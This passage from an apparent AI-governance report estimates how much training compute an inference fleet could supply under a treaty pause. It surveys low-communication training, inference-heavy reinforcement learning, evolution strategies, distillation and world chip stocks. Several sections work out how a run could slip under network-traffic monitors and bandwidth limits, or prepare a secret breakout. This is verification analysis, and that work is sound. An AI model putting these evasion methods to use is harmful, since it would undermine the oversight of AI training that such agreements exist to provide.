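Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to evade the limit by running DiLoCo on their two servers with 500 steps between exchanges. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their monitor still detected the run easily, because each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second, thousands of times the traffic of text inference. Newer methods compress the updates and send them slowly, but this run did neither.

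*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues, which avoids spikes in network traffic. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion weights, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep chips computing 95% of the time, whereas ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

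Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) takes this approach further, describing a system in which no group waits for the others. A central program on ordinary CPUs collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends the result back. The team trained a model with 12 billion weights in eight groups spread across the United States, at about the speed of the same run in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the team calls the comparison somewhat contrived because nobody would attempt ordinary training at that distance without reserving more bandwidth.

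The same team calculated the link speed needed to keep chips computing 90% of the time when a model with 5 billion weights is split over eight data centres and each step takes five seconds. Ordinary training needs 37 gigabits per second, and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.15 if it sends updates in 4 bits. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights, Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 30 gigabits (4 GB) per second for a trillion-weight model. That is less than a hundredth of the 0.9 TB per second assumed above for a rack's frontend, so an unrestricted frontend network would have far more bandwidth than it needs, even if congested.

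Some features of Google's system suit an inference fleet particularly well. It trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPU chips at once, with the slowest groups of chips at least 18% behind the fastest, and matched the quality of a version that waited for the slower groups. In another test, extra groups joined and left to imitate spare capacity at night. With four times the usual number of groups for half of the computation, training took 62% as long as it did without the extra groups. Adding groups helped ordinary training much less. An operator whose chips are less busy at night could perhaps use them in the same way.

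### Compressing the updates

SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest published low-communication run, adds heavy compression to DiLoCo. It divides the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the largest few from each chunk, rounded to 2 bits. Each group adds the unsent remainder to an error buffer, shrinks the buffer slightly every round and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient. A change that is too small to send at first can therefore accumulate until it is large enough.

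The buffer seems essential. When Google rounded its updates to 2 bits without one, the prediction error rose by 32%. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on models with 512 million weights, using eight groups and the same 10 billion tokens.

| Method | Final loss (lower is better) | Size of one update | Number of exchanges |
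|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 |
| DiLoCo, 15 steps per round | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that each group sent 2.5 TB in ordinary training and 2.8 GB in the better SparseLoCo run, almost 900 times less, with hardly any loss of quality. The model is tiny by current standards, but the larger runs lack a controlled comparison like this one.

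Compression of this kind would also have made MIRI's test harder. With the settings of the large run described next, one SparseLoCo update for an 8-billion-weight model is about 220 MB, or about 60 KB per second if sent evenly over an hour. That is less than a tenth of the image generator's peaks. MIRI's monitor also raised an alarm if traffic exceeded 2 GB in an hour, but such a run could exchange updates nine times an hour without reaching that threshold. Low-communication training of small models could probably stay under a limit of 1 MB per second, but the limit would still greatly constrain the training of large models.

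### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most with a single server of eight Nvidia B200s. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a checking program selected whose updates to accept. The table compares this run with two earlier ones of the same kind. The FLOP figures assume six operations per weight per token.

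| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | How it saved traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and 8-bit updates |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Compressed updates at every step |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | SparseLoCo with 30 steps per round |

Covenant-72B, the largest of the three, took a seventh of the computation of DeepSeek-V3. Covenant-72B's total is below the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs.

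The model performed reasonably well. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had about the same number of weights and was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse on some other tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not show how much the compression reduced quality. Lidin and colleagues could have measured this by training a second 72-billion-weight model in the ordinary way, but they did not, and it would have been expensive.

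Participants reportedly computed for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Their links were limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are not quite consistent. At the stated compression, one update is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, and downloading the updates of 19 others would take about ten minutes. Perhaps many participants had faster links than the stated limit. Even with ten-minute exchanges, the chips would have been busy two-thirds of the time on links that a household could buy.

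### A trillion weights at 10 MB per second

Covenant-72B's settings allow a rough estimate of the slowdown for a larger model under a strict bandwidth limit. Suppose each rack holds one copy of a trillion-weight model, takes ten seconds per training step and may send at most 10 MB per second, which is several times what a rack needs for text inference.

Covenant-72B's training run sent 64 values from each chunk of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each chunk therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed for full 32-bit numbers, a 146-fold compression. The same method would shrink the 4 TB pseudo-gradient of a trillion-weight model to about 27 GB, which takes 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. The 30 training steps between transfers take only 5 minutes, so a round lasts 51 minutes instead of 5, and training runs about ten times slower than it would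 with a fast network. Ordinary training would be impractical under the same limit, since sending a single 2 TB gradient would take more than two days.

From early DiLoCo experiments and a compression method tested in fine-tuning, Scher and Thiergart judged that a developer could probably exchange updates a hundredth as often and compress them a hundredfold, cutting the data sent by a factor of 10,000 compared with ordinary training with 16-bit gradients. On the same basis, Covenant-72B exchanged updates a thirtieth as often and compressed them 73-fold, a reduction of about 2,200 times. Scher and Thiergart suggested a limit of 125 KB per second, much tighter than 10 MB per second, intended to slow a 405-billion-weight run a hundredfold even if a developer achieved the full 10,000-fold reduction.

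They also considered pipeline parallelism as a way around a limit. Each group of chips would hold a few layers of one very large model and pass its intermediate results for each token to the next group, instead of exchanging whole gradients. At 125 KB per second, with 5,000 numbers per token, the network could carry only 12.5 tokens per second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 2.6 million tokens per second. A limit of 10 MB per second would allow 80 times as many tokens as 125 KB per second, and compression might add more, so this method is worth studying further for looser limits. It would require an extremely deep and narrow model, which might not train well.

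### Why the tenfold figure is uncertain

The estimate counts only the time to send an update, and receiving updates may take longer. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded everyone else's update. If twenty racks did this for a trillion-weight model, each would receive about 520 GB per round, which would take more than 14 hours at 10 MB per second. To avoid this, the owner would need a server outside the limit to merge the updates and compress the average again before sending it back. The second compression is needed because different racks choose different values to send, so the average of many sparse updates is no longer sparse. Covenant-72B did not do this second compression, so its effect on quality at that scale is unknown.

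Adding racks can also make the training results worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites several studies in which DiLoCo's results, for a fixed amount of computation, got worse as the number of groups or the steps per round increased. Google found slightly lower quality with 16 groups than with 8 on a model with 2 billion weights, and thinks that larger models and more text would reduce the difference. Sarfi and colleagues tested up to 32 groups, but a large inference fleet would have hundreds or thousands of racks.

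One problem is that a fast fleet finishes its training text in very few rounds. A Vera Rubin rack running at a sixth of its 8-bit peak could process about a million tokens per second for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token. With ten-second steps, 1,000 such racks would finish DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in about 1,600 steps. At 30 steps per round, the racks would average their work only about 50 times in the whole run, while Covenant-72B had more than 5,000 rounds. The owner would probably have to use much shorter steps and exchange updates more often. With one-second steps, each round would take 30 seconds of computing and 46 minutes of sending, so training would run about 90 times slower than if sending took no time.

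The slowdown could also be smaller. An owner could lengthen the rounds to 100 steps, as INTELLECT-1 did, and accept some loss of quality. That would reduce the slowdown to about 3.7 times, or 2.7 times if the racks kept computing while they sent data. The methods are also improving quickly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for instance, drops the requirement that all groups agree exactly after each round, so they spend less time waiting. Google reports that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, and that the quality was about the same in its tests, which went up to 9 billion weights. Small teams did much of the work on training over the internet. A state with a large fleet and limited bandwidth would have far more reason to invest in this work than companies with fast networks do now.

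On balance, ten times seems a fair central guess for a few dozen racks and an optimistic one for thousands.

### Conversion factors

The conversion factor is the training speed of a converted fleet divided by that of a purpose-built training cluster with the same peak speed. The table gives rough values for the effect of the network alone, assuming a trillion-weight model and chips that can otherwise train normally.

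| Network available | Range | Central guess |
|---|---|---|
| Full backend network | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Frontend only, racks that each hold a whole copy | 0.4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Frontend only, older eight-chip servers | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 MB per second per rack | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 MB per second per rack | 0.001 to 0.03 | 0.01 |

With a full backend, the fleet's hardware is similar to a training cluster's. The range allows for a layout better suited to inference, such as fast links within small groups of racks and lower-bandwidth links between them. The frontend figures come from the all-reduce times and the DeepSeek comparison above. The upper value for older servers assumes that engineers halve the traffic inside each copy of the model.

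At the limit of 10 MB per second, the top of the range assumes 100 steps per round and the bottom assumes one-second steps. The last row repeats the calculation with a tenth of the bandwidth. None of these values includes the extra training needed to make up for any quality lost by exchanging less. That extra training could be small or considerable.

The strict limits matter mainly for a secret breakout. An owner who had openly left the agreement could switch off a software limit at once and replace missing cables over time, which would raise the factor towards the values at the top of the table.

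Even if a limit stopped all communication between racks, each rack could still train a model by itself. A fleet of 1,000 racks would therefore have a conversion factor of at least 0.001, because one rack could train one model at full speed. A single rack as fast as the Vera Rubin could be enough to break the training ban in MIRI's draft.

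## Training methods that consist mostly of inference

A slow network limits ordinary training because the copies of the model must repeatedly exchange updates. Reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training leading models, needs much less communication because most of its computation is inference, which the copies can run independently. An inference fleet is therefore much better suited to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

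### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning starts with a model that can already do some of the tasks it is being trained on. Training then repeats four stages to make the model's successful behaviour more likely.

1. Copies of the model generate rollouts, which are attempts at tasks such as maths problems or software repairs. Each task gets several attempts.
2. A program scores every attempt, for example by checking the answer or running tests on the code.
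3. A training cluster runs a backward pass over the rollouts and updates the weights, so that attempts with above-average scores for their task become more likely and the rest less likely.
4. The cluster sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 in the update and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts for zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Researchers call this version of the method GRPO.

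Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, called rollouts. Rollouts go stale as the model's weights change, so the chips must keep producing new ones. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) says that generating rollouts can take up most of the time in each training step. Rollouts took 50 to 76% of step time in the tests that *TAILROLL* (2026) describes. *SortedRL* (2026) puts their share of computing resources at 70% for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and predicts a larger share as models take on longer tasks.

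*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate, reporting a run that used 4 to 4.5 times as much computing for inference as for training. This ratio is hard to reconcile with a count of operations. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, and the team trained on each accepted rollout once, so it would have had to discard more than nine-tenths of the tokens it generated. Perhaps the team compared the capacity of the chips instead. Capacity is the more useful measure for a converted fleet anyway, because generation keeps a chip busy while leaving most of its arithmetic speed unused.

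### Runs that separate rollouts from training

Current systems commonly put rollouts and training on separate groups of chips, as *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open tools for distributed training, took this separation furthest with INTELLECT-2. It started with QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and let volunteers around the world generate the rollouts on their own chips, while only a central cluster updated the weights.

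Each round, the cluster sent out 62 GB of weights, which took 14 minutes on average. The delay did little harm because the volunteers' chips kept generating rollouts with older weights. In a trial on a model with 1.5 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rollouts up to four updates old worked as well as fresh ones.

The two-week project did not improve the model much. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on AIME 2025 hardly changed. The model also got slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. The run is good evidence that the logistics work, but we can't infer much from it about how much a fleet could achieve with them.

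*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains with a model of 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active for each token. Reinforcement learning used 16 servers for training and 44 for generating rollouts, each with eight H200s (H100s with more memory). The generating servers ran independently, and their total output grew in proportion to their number. The table compares the result with GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai had made from the same base model.

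| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 |

Scores were still rising when the team stopped. Some of the gain came from training the model on another model's answers before reinforcement learning began. The project used 512 H200s, all on one fast network, over two months, including trials. If the chips averaged a tenth of their 16-bit peak, the project used about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the 10^23 at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban further training of an old model.

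The closest precedent for a converted inference service is Fireworks, a company of the kind that a pause would leave in business, which did the inference part of a trillion-weight training run for Cursor. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and reports scores at the level of the leading models on public programming tests. The model has 1.04 trillion weights, and Cursor sent each new version to Fireworks through ordinary cloud storage, according to Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* confirms that the company generated rollouts for Cursor on several clusters.

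Such runs need not be large. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes training GLM-5, a model with about 800 billion weights, on software tasks using 224 H200s in 28 servers. Each step used 256 rollouts and took less than five minutes.

### A small training cluster and a large fleet

A rough calculation suggests that about one in eight of a fleet's racks, or fewer, would have to train. Take a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a fleet of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks, each able to train on about a million tokens per second. Suppose each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second on long tasks, a fifth of the rough upper figure MIRI uses for inference. A rack of 72 chips then generates 144,000 tokens per second. If training uses every token, one training rack can keep up with 1,000,000 / 144,000, or about 7, generating racks. If the owner discards most rollouts because the tasks were too easy or too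 hard to teach the model anything, one training rack can keep up with many more.

| Share of generated tokens used in training | Generating racks per training rack | Training racks in a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 126 |
| A quarter | 28 | 35 |
| One in twenty | 139 | 7 |

Only the training racks need fast links to each other. The rest of the fleet continues to run inference. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that a run can use one kind of chip for rollouts and another for training, so the inference chips don't need to be good at training. Nvidia's H20, for example, would do well at rollouts.

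However, a larger fleet speeds up learning only up to a point. *TAILROLL* gives a lower bound on the time to finish a batch of rollouts, which is the total work divided by the number of inference engines or the time of the longest single rollout, whichever is greater. Past a certain fleet size, extra racks only allow more attempts per update. Prime Intellect reports that some coding tasks take hours. Its system updates the weights without waiting for them, but it has to drop rollouts that began with weights that are too old. The owner would also need enough tasks of the right difficulty, with reliable scoring, to keep so many chips busy.

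Reinforcement learning uses the network mainly to send out new weights. *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports cutting the median time for each 1.6 TB update of GLM-5.2 from 86 seconds to 3.9 on a fast network. Ordinary training exchanges a similar amount of data at every step, often every few seconds, while a reinforcement learning step takes minutes. Rules based on network traffic are therefore weaker against reinforcement learning than against pretraining. They still have some effect, since a rack limited to 10 MB per second would wait 28 hours for 1 TB of new weights. MIRI says its limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning, and leaves open whether a developer could make significant gains this way.

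### Training without a backward pass

Even the small training cluster in these runs needs a backward pass. Evolution strategies replace it with trial and error.

1. Every worker starts with the same weights and adds its own small random change to them.
2. It runs the changed model on some tasks, using forward passes only, and scores the result.
3. The workers exchange their scores.
4. Each worker recreates everyone's random changes from shared seeds, multiplies each change by its score, and adds a small multiple of the average to the original weights.

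The new weights are M + (α/N) Σ fᵢEᵢ, where M is the old weights, Eᵢ is one of the N random changes, fᵢ is its score and α sets the step size. Suppose four workers change one weight by +1, −1, +1 and −1 units and score 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The average of change times score is (0.6 − 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.1, so the weight goes up.

Evolution strategies are a type of zeroth-order method, which uses the value of the score but not its gradient. The simplest zeroth-order method tests two versions of the model per update, made by shifting the current weights in opposite directions. MeZO, a 2023 method of this kind, needs little more memory than inference and performed about as well as ordinary methods in fine-tuning.

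The weakness of all these methods is noise. Each trial gives one score for a change to billions of weights at once, whereas a backward pass gives a separate slope for every weight. Averaging over many trials reduces the noise, but it used to be very slow on GPUs because every trial needed its own version of each large matrix in the model.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called EGGROLL that largely removes this overhead. EGGROLL builds each random change by multiplying two thin matrices, so a trial on a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The chip can multiply by the shared weights for all trials together and add a correction for each trial, which takes little compute. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference.

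| Model | Task | With EGGROLL | With ordinary methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion weights | Countdown, a number puzzle | 35% correct | 23% with GRPO, on the same GPU for the same time |
| RWKV-7, 14 billion weights | AIME 2025 | From 7% to 33% in 12 hours on 32 GPUs | GRPO needed too much memory |
| A tiny 8-bit model | Pretraining to predict characters | Error of 3.40 bits per byte | 3.58, with about 1/180 of the GPU-hours |

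The fine-tuning results look good partly because the set-up favoured EGGROLL. RWKV-7 has an unusual design that needs no growing cache for each conversation, so one GPU could run 1,024 attempts at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. On Qwen models, which use the standard Transformer design, Sarkar and colleagues found the two methods about equal. They also cite *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), which changed all of a model's weights with evolution strategies and beat GRPO on the number puzzle. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way can lose abilities they had before.

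Evolution strategies can improve a model of moderate size that already works, but they are untested for building a frontier model from scratch and would probably need a great deal of compute. The model pretrained with them had six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and needed over a million trials per update to get its best result. With two trials per update, as in MeZO, it did much worse. The ordinary model it was compared with had a different design and used plain gradient descent, which generally suits Transformers badly, so the true gap in compute is probably more than 180 times. Even at 180 times, matching DeepSeek-V3's training would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and nobody has shown that the ratio would hold for a model roughly a hundred thousand times larger.

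Evolution strategies need no stored gradients and, in their simplest form, no optimizer state, so they matter for chips that seem unable to train. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would then need about 1 TB of memory, or 2,000 Groq 3 LPUs, instead of the 32,000 needed to hold a full training state. Evolution strategies can also work with low-precision arithmetic. Rounding a 7-billion-weight model to 8 bits left it unable to solve any school maths problems, and Sarkar and colleagues used the evolution strategy EGGROLL to restore part of its ability.

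A chip that doesn't support the backward pass could therefore probably fine-tune a model if its owner can rewrite the weights, which isn't possible on Taalas chips. No published experiment has tested this on Groq's hardware or with a trillion weights, where rounding might erase small updates. Groq's chips are still inference-only by design for pretraining large models, but less clearly so for fine-tuning them.

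### Progress stored as data

An owner can prepare for later training during the pause without updating any weights. A deployed model can write solutions, explanations and records of long tasks, and a program can keep the ones that pass a check. The owner can later train another model on these outputs, a method called distillation. Generating the outputs changes no weights, so it would not count as a training run under the definition in MIRI's draft. It is also much the same activity as answering customers.

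Before reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3's base model on about 217 billion tokens of existing data, much of it reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. At six operations per active weight per token, this training took 6 × 1.2 × 10^10 × 2.17 × 10^11, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a small fraction of what pretraining takes. At 144,000 tokens per second, one rack could generate that much text in about 17 days.

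Distillation can transfer much of a model's skill to a much smaller one. Jaghouar and colleagues tested a 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which is about twenty times larger. The smaller model scored 69.9 on AIME 2024, against 78.6 for DeepSeek-R1, and 55.1 against 64.1 on programming. It also trailed on every other test. An owner can do somewhat better than plain copying by generating many attempts at a hard problem and training only on the correct ones.

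Inference can also prepare the tasks for reinforcement learning. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on an unfiltered set of maths problems, its rewards barely improved. They then had the model attempt each problem eight times and removed those that were too easy or too hard. After that, rewards rose significantly. An owner could sort problems this way during a pause and avoid a failed run afterwards. Such material stays useful for months at least. Prime Intellect released SYNTHETIC-2, a set of four million reasoning records, in July 2025, and INTELLECT-3's programming tasks drew heavily on it later that year.

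Rollouts for reinforcement learning do not stay usable in the same way. Senghaas and colleagues discarded any that spanned more than eight versions of the model, so an owner could not generate all the rollouts for a long run in advance. Old rollouts would still serve as examples for distillation, which would give a later run a better starting point.

The amount of text would hardly be a constraint. At the same speed, 1,000 racks could generate 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, in a little over a day. But most of that text would repeat what the model already knows, and an owner could check it automatically only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

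Somala describes a cycle in which reasoning models write data that improves the next base model, which then becomes a stronger reasoning model and writes better data. Each round of this cycle requires training, so while a pause holds, the owner can keep collecting data but cannot use it to improve the model that writes it. Later data would be better only if the owner used more compute for each answer, found better ways to check the answers or gave the model harder tasks.

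## How much training compute an inference fleet could supply

The amount of pretraining that a converted fleet could do is the product of five numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × conversion factor × time

The chip count is in H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a purpose-built training cluster achieves in practice. The conversion factor accounts for the further loss from training on a fleet laid out for inference, which depends mostly on the network between racks. Time is the length of the training run, excluding preparation.

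### A million H100-equivalents

With a conversion factor of 1, a fleet of one million H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation performs 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, it would supply about 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Conversion factor | FLOP in 30 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 56 minutes | 19 days |
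| 0.1 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 9 hours | 193 days |
| 0.01 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 4 days | 5.3 years |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The larger benchmark, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is approximately the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists it as the largest known training run. Companies seldom publish the size of their runs, so there have probably been larger ones since. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace has continued since mid-2025, the largest runs now take around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and matching one would take ten times as long as the times in the last column.

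The 56-minute figure measures capacity. No training run could finish that fast, because its steps have to happen one after another.

The two lower factors are the central guesses for racks limited to 10 MB and 1 MB per second. They suit a few dozen racks and may be too high here, because a million H100-equivalents is about 1,600 Vera Rubin racks or 5,500 older GB200 racks. Without a bandwidth limit, modern racks would have a factor of about 0.8 on the frontend network and 0.9 with the full backend.

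### Utilisation

DeepSeek achieved a third of 16-bit peak with V3, slightly above the 30% figure. Meta's training speed for Llama 3.1 405B on roughly 16,000 H100s works out to 39% of peak.

Scher and colleagues assume a much higher throughput in their treaty calculations, half of the chip's 8-bit peak. That equals the full 16-bit peak, so it would make every time in the table about 3.3 times shorter. No published run of DeepSeek-V3's size has come close to that throughput, but it is a sensible assumption for setting a safety limit. A team new to training on its hardware might get only 20% of the 16-bit peak.

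The estimate also depends slightly on how chips are counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips delivered by the main designers, converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak 8-bit speed. Using 16-bit speed would give the same result for most chips, but a Rubin GPU counts as nearly nine H100s at 8 bits and only four at 16. Training on Rubins in 16 bits would therefore supply less than half the compute that the formula predicts. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, so its utilisation fits the 8-bit count reasonably well.

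### The world's stock of chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because data centres take three to six months to install the chips they buy.

The stock has grown a great deal since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large sites operating or under construction in July 2026. Together they amounted to 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide, which implies a worldwide total of about 44 million. If the 12 million includes unfinished sites, that total is too high.

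A second method gives a similar estimate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that AI computing capacity grows 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would grow to just under 50 million sold by December 2026, with 30 to 40 million of them running. Forty million is a reasonable round estimate of the present stock. It excludes chips from small designers and includes retired chips, but neither should change it much.

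### How much of the stock serves models

The best figures for individual developers are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and counts all the computing power they used, owned or rented.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
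| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable of the large ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that capacity among Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each server draws. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill came to 1.64 million, close to the estimate based on power. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on an investor memo by OpenAI, a competitor with a motive to make Anthropic look small.

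Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research, which includes training, in 2025. Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. No comparable figure is public for the other three developers or for the world. The five developers together used less than half of the world's AI chips. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, or the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Half is a workable but rough guess for the share of a large fleet that does inference.

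A pause would immediately raise inference's share of compute. Chips that had been training or running experiments would have no permitted use except inference, so their owners would either switch them off or use them to serve users. OpenAI's inference fleet could double this way without any new chips. The added chips would also be easier to convert back than the rest of the fleet, because they would still have a backend network and training software unless the agreement required the owner to remove them. Estimates based on today's inference share are therefore closer to a minimum than to a central figure.

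### Company fleets

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, based on a planned $50 billion of spending. That would bring it to around 7 million H100-equivalents by now, with 3.5 million serving users if the even split still holds. At 30% utilisation and a factor of 0.8, the half serving users could supply 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 30 days, more than four times the compute used to train Grok 4.

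OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily do this alone, because they rent nearly all of their chips. A tenant might be able to load training software without telling anyone, but it would need the building owner's help to replace a cable. OpenAI also does not control all the chips that serve its models. Microsoft runs them for its own customers on additional chips, with perhaps a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to reassign such capacity to research. Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used combined, although it rents out a large part of that capacity.

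Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. So an American administration that wanted to convert the country's fleet would have to persuade or compel only a handful of companies.

### National fleets

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents is split in those proportions, the United States has about 29 million and China about 4 million. If half of each country's stock does inference, the US inference fleet has about 14 million H100-equivalents and China's has about 2 million.

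The Chinese figure is less certain because customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Licensed imports could also add to China's stock. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for sales to China of the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s under the new policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. But *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved imports on a large scale. Admitting them would add about 15%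 to China's stock.

By comparison, the million H20s that China had by 2025 are equivalent to only about 150,000 H100s. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but those would be of little use in a breakout, since the host country could disconnect them.

The next table shows how long each inference fleet would take to supply 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, using either all of its chips or a tenth of them.

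| Fleet | H100-equivalents converted | Frontend network only (0.8) | 10 MB per second per rack (0.1) | 1 MB per second per rack (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all | 3.5 million | 7 days | 55 days | 1.5 years |
| OpenAI, a tenth | 350,000 | 69 days | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| China, all | 2 million | 12 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| China, a tenth | 200,000 | 4 months | 2.6 years | 26 years |
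| United States, all | 14 million | 2 days | 14 days | 4.5 months |
| United States, a tenth | 1.4 million | 17 days | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |

The shortest times in the table are too optimistic for a single model, because a national fleet is spread across many sites. The 60 or so sites in Liang's article average about 200,000 H100-equivalents each. A run that spanned dozens of them would need low-communication training over long distances, at a scale nobody has reported trying, so a government might prefer to use one site. An average site with its full backend network could supply 10^24 FLOP in about five hours and 5 × 10^26 FLOP in three and a half months. The other sites could run experiments, generate data or train other models.

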